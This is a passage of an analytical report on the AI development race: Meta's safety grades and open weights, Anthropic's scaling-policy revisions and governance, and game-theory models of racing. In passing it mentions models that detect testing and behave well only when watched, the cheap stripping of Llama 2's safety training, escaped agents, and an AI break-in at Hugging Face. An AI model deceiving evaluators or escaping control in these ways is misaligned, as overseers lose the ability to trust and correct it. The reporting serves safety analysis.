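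| Edition | Meta's grade | Meta's score | Meta's rank | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | F | 0.65 | 6th of 6 | 2.13 |
| December 2025 | D | 1.10 | 6th of 8 | 2.67 |
| July 2026 | D+ | 1.32 | 4th of 9 | 2.66 |

The scores in the last two rows come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta's jump from sixth to fourth looks bigger than it is, because in December 2025 it was only 0.07 points behind fourth-placed xAI.

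In July 2026 the panel gave Meta a C− for its safety framework and an F for existential safety, meaning its plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. The institute wanted measurable thresholds and audits, and criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It also named Meta as one of four companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the board's new role.

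Meta answered the institute's survey. Zuckerberg defended the company's approach more broadly on 10 August in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, where he rejects the idea that developers should perfect one benevolent superintelligence. He argues that no single system could serve everybody because people's values conflict. He thinks safety will come from a balance of power in which billions of people have AI agents that serve their own goals and check each other. His view implies that companies should not be graded on their plans for controlling a single superintelligence.

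Zuckerberg illustrates the argument with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win unfairly, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. The example works because both sides can use their lawyers before the verdict. But an attacker could release an engineered virus before anyone had prepared a defence. Zuckerberg would deal with this by controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of treatments, and he would change strategy if harm began to appear.

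He also argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will by then have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals. Meta's own framework gives a reason to doubt this, because its loss-of-control scenarios include models that recognise when someone is testing or monitoring them and behave well only then. Such a model could satisfy billions of users for a long time without being aligned with them.

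### What open weights do to a race

Meta returned to releasing models openly in August 2026 with a small one, Muse Glimmer. On 15 October it released the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two desktop computers (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta launched Muse Wonder the same week but kept its weights private, so for now it gives away older models and sells access to its best one.

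Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study a model's internal workings and test its safeguards, which they can do only to a limited extent through a website. Open weights also give people an alternative to the largest companies. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026), which has worked to destroy Meta's business model, backed Zuckerberg on this point because it fears that oligarchs will control AI.

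Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easier to remove. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason and reported that the model met its thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the model but promised the full evaluation report for later. This delay matters more for open weights than for a chatbot, because Meta cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

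Open models also limit what the leading companies can charge. Those from Chinese developers have pushed American firms to lower prices and build cheaper models, AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). When a good model is free, customers pay only for what a better one adds. A company that sells models must therefore stay ahead of the free ones, which is a reason to release sooner. Lower prices also leave it less money for the next model, which could slow the race, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

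Zuckerberg expects the race to stay close. He writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that delaying American releases by a month could let foreign developers move ahead. He also thinks any laboratory that refuses to let its AI direct substantial compute towards improving itself will fall behind. But he accepts that American companies could take more time over safety if their lead grew to more than a few months. Open release tends to shorten that lead, because foreign developers can also download the weights.

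## Anthropic: a company founded on safety that joined the same race

OpenAI's founders set up their laboratory in 2015 because they did not trust Google with AGI. In 2020, seven members of its staff left because they worried that OpenAI under Sam Altman was not on course to develop AI safely, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). They founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. All seven were still running the company together when it went public in November 2026.

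### The argument for joining a race one thinks dangerous

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps starting within a decade, and that it was not confident this would go well. It admitted that almost everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong. Together with its later policies, its case for building the technology anyway runs roughly like this:

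1. Powerful AI is coming soon, whoever builds it.
2. Researchers need frontier models to learn how to make such AI safe.
3. Frontier models cost so much that whoever builds them needs customers and large investors.
4. A careful developer at the frontier can persuade rivals and lawmakers to adopt better standards.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm of adding another strong competitor.
6. Therefore a careful group should start a company and compete.

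The belief that powerful AI is coming anyway is partly self-fulfilling. Altman gave the same reason for starting OpenAI, and each new company made AGI look more inevitable to the founders of the next. Even if AGI is certain to arrive, it could arrive later, which would give safety researchers more time. Anthropic replies in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That is a stronger reason for a company to stay at the frontier than to found one, since Anthropic had no position to lose in 2021.

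Some safety research can be done without a frontier model. Pranav Gade and colleagues used Meta's free Llama 2 to show how cheaply anyone can remove safety training, and METR investigated OpenAI's escaped agents without building any of its own. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because the chatbots of 2023 could not have done it. The argument shows that safety researchers need access to the best models, but other developers could in principle provide that access. Anthropic's founders had reason to doubt that OpenAI or Google would give them enough.

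Depending on customers and investors also creates a problem of incentives. The researcher Andy Matuschak, in notes on Anthropic's essay, objected that it never discussed them. He thought founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that any claim that Anthropic would resist those incentives needed a long justification. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. Anthropic's answers were its legal structure and its safety policy.

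The hardest claim to defend is that the benefits outweigh the effect on the race. Suppose a new competitor increases the safety research done each year by a fraction $a$ but shortens the time before dangerous AI arrives by a fraction $b$. The world gets more safety research in total only if

$$(1+a)(1-b) > 1$$

If Anthropic's entry cut ten years to eight, $b$ would be 0.2, and yearly safety research would have to rise by more than 25 per cent to make up for it. Nobody has measured either number. The formula also treats every year of research as equally useful, but Anthropic would say that research on the most advanced models is worth more.

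Anthropic at first tried not to speed up the race. It had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, releasing it to the public only in 2023, after ChatGPT. Claude therefore did not prompt Google's "code red". Anthropic's early restraint is harder to see now that its best model leads some rankings and rivals price their models against it.

### The promise to pause

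In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gave outsiders specific commitments to hold it to. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. If a model showed a particular dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce the stricter safeguards of the next level. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic largely left the safeguards for the highest levels to be written later.

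A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had believed that Anthropic promised not to push AI capabilities forward, and had asked its employees about this. Many denied that the company had made this promise. But employees said more than a dozen times that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment that bound Anthropic "to a mast", like Odysseus.

Anthropic (2026) has kept a public record of the changes since then:

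| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three; planned safeguards described in more detail |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; separate thresholds for automating junior research work and for greatly speeding up AI progress |
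| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; the promise to pause alone removed |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More powers for Anthropic's trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
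| 3.4 | July 2026 | Same basic structure as 3.0 |

Some of the early changes were routine and reasonable. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it argued that a longer interval between tests would prevent rushed work. Version 2.2 is more troubling, because Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month that it first had to apply Level 3 safeguards to a model. But it did apply the safeguards, and it built filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons.

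Anthropic also widened its exception for competitors. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an analysis of version 2.0, quotes the start of a new footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, mainly because of competitors.

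Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the company's tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. Second, the American government had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no company could meet the highest security standards by itself, since the research institute RAND considered its own top security level, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

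An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic now publishes two lists of measures, one that it plans to carry out whatever others do and a more demanding one that it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even top-ranking states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. For such a model, Anthropic's own list commits it to exploratory security projects, complete records of critical development work, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and published reports with an outside review. Anthropic promises to follow the industry list only when it can be confident that the other relevant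 developers are doing the same.

If every developer made its promise conditional in this way, they could all continue without breaking their promises. Conditional promises can still help if someone can verify what each company is doing, and Anthropic says that outside bodies should judge developers' safety cases. Until such bodies exist, the new promise restrains Anthropic much less than the old one.

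Anthropic feared that if a careful developer paused, reckless ones would take over, but it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It gave up its promise to pause before finding out what keeping it would lead to. Outsiders instead get risk reports every three to six months, and expert reviewers will examine some of them with few or no redactions. Outsiders should learn more about Claude's dangers from these reports than they did from the old policy, but the reports do not oblige Anthropic to pause.

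In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now think no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. The company has since behaved better than this suggests. In the week it rewrote the policy, it accepted a Pentagon ban rather than drop two limits on military use, and in November it delayed training its next model. But it chose to do both, and the old promise was meant for occasions when Anthropic would rather not stop.

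### Did rivals copy the policy?

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top" on safety. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The dates roughly fit, since OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta followed in February 2025.

The British government also encouraged companies to publish safety policies, asking leading developers for theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. Google published its framework just before a second summit, in Seoul, where developers jointly promised to write such documents. These companies might have published something similar without Anthropic, though its policy gave them a model to work from.

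A framework is also easy to publish. Anthropic says some companies have introduced filters like its own for questions about biological weapons. These are better evidence of its influence, because filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists. It also says the ideas behind these voluntary policies helped shape legislation. California, New York and the European Union have moved to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. If Anthropic helped bring about those laws, they are its strongest argument for joining the race, because they also cover companies that ignore its example.

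In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research centre GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund worried that rivals would use Anthropic's rewritten policy to justify weakening their own commitments. Within two months Meta had weakened its promise to stop work on the most dangerous models. Nothing shows that Meta was following Anthropic. But the evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's 2023 policy is also mostly timing, so Anthropic cannot easily claim credit for that while ignoring its possible influence on Meta.

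### The trust and the founders

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form protects directors who put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two.

The company therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It can now elect four of the seven, although one of those seats needs additional approval. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint their own successors.

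The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

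The trust can remove the directors it elects, and Anthropic must notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. It does not set the company's strategy. Its influence depends on whom it elects and whether those directors are willing to oppose Amodei.

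The trust has been slow to use its main power, which is appointing directors. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October it had not replaced him, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei could break most ties. For at least four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted management on their own. The post also notes that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which probably lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

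Before the share offering, Anthropic gave a company owned by its seven founders a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, however many other shares exist. This vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

On paper, Anthropic's governance structure is closer to what DeepMind's founders wanted than anything Google offered them. Outsiders can choose most of the board, and no parent company can dismiss those outsiders. But OpenAI's directors also had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive in 2023, and they lost when they used it because the staff sided with him. At Anthropic, the founders lead the staff, hold most of the general vote and have worked together for years.

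### Google as the owner of a rival

Amazon and Google are two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders. They owned 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of its stock after the offering, before a small dilution from extra shares (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). At the offer price, their stakes were worth about $159 billion and $147 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Neither company can use these shares to vote on general matters.

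For every dollar of market value that Anthropic takes from Google's own AI business, Google gets about 13 cents back through its shares in Anthropic. Google also earns money as a supplier, because Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on its cloud, as well as $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not Anthropic uses all the capacity. The shares and the cloud contract give Google slightly less reason to want Anthropic to fail. Google says it is not in a race, but its investment helps pay for one by financing a competitor whose releases put pressure on Gemini.

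Suppliers' contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence the company. Anthropic could also turn to another supplier in a dispute, which OpenAI could hardly have done in its early years with Microsoft.

### The share offering of November 2026

Anthropic went public at $83 a share. The base offering raised about $81 billion, the most any company had raised by going public, and a private sale to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies brought in another $26 billion. Including extra shares sold by the banks, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs. On 19 November, its first day of trading, the stock closed at $97.17, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). The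 17 per cent rise took the company's value from about $1.5 trillion to about $1.75 trillion.

Investors bought into a company that warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

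Anthropic's spending commitments also make slowing down more expensive. It had about $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. During a pause in training, it could use much of that capacity to serve customers. But it would need growing revenue to pay the later bills, and customers could move to a rival with a better model.

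Anthropic told public shareholders in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which shareholders vote. Their votes count for more if most of the founders cannot agree, because the founders' share then generally follows the public vote. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the founders lose their special share if fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 consecutive days and a further 450 days pass. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but only about a third of the board would stand each year, and the trust would keep its majority.

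This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to take more risks and from those who want it to take fewer. Both groups can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and attract staff with stock, so investors can put pressure on the company without winning a vote.

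## Does racing reduce safety? Models and experiments

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause largely because of what it expected rivals to do, and Google released a chatbot within months of ChatGPT after keeping one private for more than a year. Each decision had several causes, so the companies' histories cannot show how much competition alone mattered. Game theorists model a race with a few equations and work out what each company would do if it wanted the best result for itself. They can then change one feature at a time, such as the number of companies, to see its effect.

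### How a close rival makes the leader less careful

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that predates OpenAI and appeared in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

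A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ it does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $d$. The follower can overtake a leader with safety level $s$ only by choosing a safety level below $s - d$. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under $s - d$, which is also what winning is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability $s$ and the follower gets $s(1 - e)$. Staying behind is at least as good for the follower as long as

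$$s(1-e) \ge s - d, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{d}{e}$$

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of $d/e$ and no more, or complete safety if $d/e$ is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with $d$ as the gap between the best two. For a gap of 0.2 it gives these results:

| Enmity $e$ | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
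| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The same team wins in every row, so neither team improves its position by cutting safety. At $e = 0.5$, two completely careful teams would get 1 and 0.5. In the race the leader gets 0.4 and the follower 0.2, so both would do better if they could agree to be careful. A bigger lead would also help, since a gap of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe.

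Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, drawing each at random between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. They compared teams that know everybody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, not even their own. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

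| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest here, because a team that cannot see a rival close behind has less reason to take risks. Which of the other two rows is safer depends on the parameters. With two teams and both $e$ and $\mu$ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when teams know everybody's capability and 78 per cent when they know only their own.

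Adding teams usually increases the risk, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

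Published rankings let today's developers see roughly how close their rivals are, so they resemble the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model that know everyone's capability. But the model's teams choose their safety level only once, whereas real companies watch and respond to each other for years.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, asked when companies would hold back together. They considered two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or not, and gave each outcome a value for one of them:

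| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | A | B |
| Company is careless | C | D |

If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability $p$, being careful pays when

$$pA + (1-p)B > pC + (1-p)D$$

Each part of the inequality gives one of their five conditions for cooperation:

- High trust: each company thinks the other is likely to be careful ($p$ is high).
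- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful (A is high).
- Low exposure: a careful company loses little if its rival is careless (B is not too low).
- Low advantage: a careless company gains little from a careful rival (C is low).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both are careless (D is low).

Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets 12 and the other gets 0. Carelessness is then the better choice whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single encounter even complete trust in the rival doesn't change the result. If fines or lost customers cut the payoff of 12 to 8, being careful becomes the better choice once the probability that the rival is careful exceeds two-thirds. If the companies also came to think that a careless race would end badly for both, and the payoff of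 4 fell to 1, that threshold would drop to one-third.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate more easily, because each can reward or punish the other later. Trust and distrust also tend to reinforce themselves. Hassabis's refusal in about 2019 of OpenAI's offer to cooperate near AGI fits this account, because he had reason to doubt that OpenAI would honour an agreement. Askell and colleagues add that a close race makes cooperation harder, because leading companies that are nearly level gain more by cheating and so expect more cheating from each other.

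*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the rewards of racing may be smaller than supporters think, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In the example, a company that expects its rival to copy whatever it does is choosing between payoffs of 10 and 4, and should be careful. If it expects its rival to race regardless, it is choosing between 0 and 4, and should race. Much of the disagreement over racing is therefore about how rivals would respond to restraint.

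### More competitors and bigger budgets

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. In the model, when more firms share the industry's resources, each firm puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

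Beyond a critical number of firms, the race continues even though the firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope" to win. This could explain why some company heads warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

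The effect of extra resources depends on the same critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. In a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and safety, but in a crowded market the extra goes disproportionately into speed. Limiting developers' compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry of two or three companies.

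In this model, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly also makes its rivals slow down, because they feel less pressure. Anthropic argued the opposite when it dropped its promise to pause, saying that if it paused, careless developers would set the pace. The published summary does not show how large the rivals' response would be, and if it were small, Anthropic's argument would still largely hold.

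### Gan's estimate of how much faster rivals go

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified that response and the race as a whole. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers three laboratories during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5 per cent of its compute to safety and chooses how much to use to make models more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive.

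Two forces make the laboratories go faster than they would like as a group. A catastrophe would destroy all three businesses, but each laboratory takes into account only its own share of the danger it adds. Each month of lead also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, at the others' expense. Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much danger one more month removes. With $N$ laboratories, each stops accelerating when that benefit reaches

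$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $r$ is the rate at which the laboratories discount the future, $\kappa$ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan uses three laboratories, with $r$ at 0.25 per cent a month, $\kappa$ at 7.5 per cent and $\pi$ at one-half, which gives a threshold of about 8.3 per cent a month. A common rule serving all three would require only $r$, or 0.25 per cent. Competing laboratories therefore refuse a delay unless it removes about 33 times as much danger as they would require under a common rule.

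| Situation | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Same, but no prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
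| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If one of the three laboratories adopted the slower pace alone, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and they would not react at all to a very small cut in its pace. Forcing every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety would reduce the risk only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because the laboratories would respond by racing harder. For similar reasons, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

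If the laboratories published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Meta is far from this ideal, since it keeps its best model private and gives away older ones.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability. The model could match that assumption only if the prize was important. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the prize accounts on average for 44 per cent of the extra danger from racing, down from 65 per cent.

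### When rivals can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change the speed of their technological progress at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$, between 0 and the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only while at least one firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

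The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves, moving only as fast as safety knowledge. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race:

- If the hazard is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is worth the risk even to the two firms together, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does. Racing at all times is no longer stable, but pacing is.
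- In between, both are stable. Each firm paces itself if it expects the other to, and otherwise races.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advanced faster, at $g = 0.8$, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Firms facing a constant hazard of 0.45 could not avoid racing in the first case, but in the second they could keep to the pace of safety research. Faster safety research can slow a race in this model because firms that keep to its pace give up less growth.

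Pacing is easier to maintain than to start. If technology is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up years of growth while still exposed to danger.

Fudenberg and Koh also considered models that firms develop in secret and release later. In the middle range, each firm paces itself because it expects its rival to start racing if it doesn't. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before the rival reacts, and if the delay is long enough, pacing breaks down. Such delays do occur, as when Anthropic held back the first Claude.

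Information therefore has the opposite effect here from the one Armstrong and colleagues found. In a single contest, it shows the leader how close it is to losing. In a long contest, firms can also use it to detect cheating and respond. AI development mostly resembles a long contest, although a company that thought AGI was a few months away might behave as if it were in a single one.

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms that can stop but cannot restart. They begin with Hassabis, who was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei agreed. When the risk is high enough, firms in the model want the same thing, so their problem is coordination. If each firm can immediately see when another stops, and they know each other to be rational, they stop before the risk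 outweighs the rewards.

Both firms may race until disaster is certain if news that one has stopped travels slowly, or if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster news can do harm, because each firm would rather stop second and faster news means it loses little by waiting for the other.

### An experiment with Safe and Unsafe choices

All of this concerns imaginary firms that calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar position. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology against another company, and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A choice earned points and moved the company forward:

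| Own choice | Points if rival chose Safe | Points if rival chose Unsafe | Steps forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

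Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected less Unsafe play at 90 per cent than at 60, but the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. People responded to danger, but only when it differed greatly between groups.

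The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one of the later analyses, the odds were about 2.3 times as high. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads from one company to another. But the researchers looked for the pattern only after their predictions had failed, and in their planned analysis the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

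The claim in the paper's title has even weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

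The rewards also gave players reasons to choose Unsafe besides fear of falling behind. Unsafe always earned more points in the round itself. In a nine-round game, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did would win the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback even in the riskiest group. In the 10 per cent group, two players who always chose Unsafe for nine rounds could expect about 61 points each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

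The experiment's main limitation is that every participant had a rival, so it did not test whether people would have been more careful without one. That would require a group playing alone for the same rewards. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the greatest fears about AI are of harm to everyone. Online volunteers playing for a few minutes are a poor stand-in for company directors, though the effect of the opponent's last move is similar to findings from many other repeated games.

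### Why competition might make AI safer

Most industries compete without making their products unsafe. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market first, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to customers, courts and regulators, who together make accidents expensive for the companies that cause them. Customers also pay more for products they trust, so companies have reason to test carefully and protect their reputations. Alphabet's shares, for example, fell sharply after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in 2023.

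Being first may also matter less than companies in the race think. Later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they know more about what customers and regulators want. Askell and colleagues cite studies concluding that latecomers' advantages are often larger than those of going first. Anthropic released its first chatbot after OpenAI did and now has the top model on some rankings.

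Safety research can also make a product better. In 2017 Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and other researchers concerned with safety showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this kind of training to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, which answers questions. A LessWrong commenter on the Armstrong paper similarly argued that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world.

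It is easy to add this to the model. Suppose that a fraction $k$ of what a team gives up in speed for safety comes back as a better product, so that its score is $c - (1-k)s$. The leader's safety level then rises from $d/e$ to

$$\frac{d}{e(1-k)}$$

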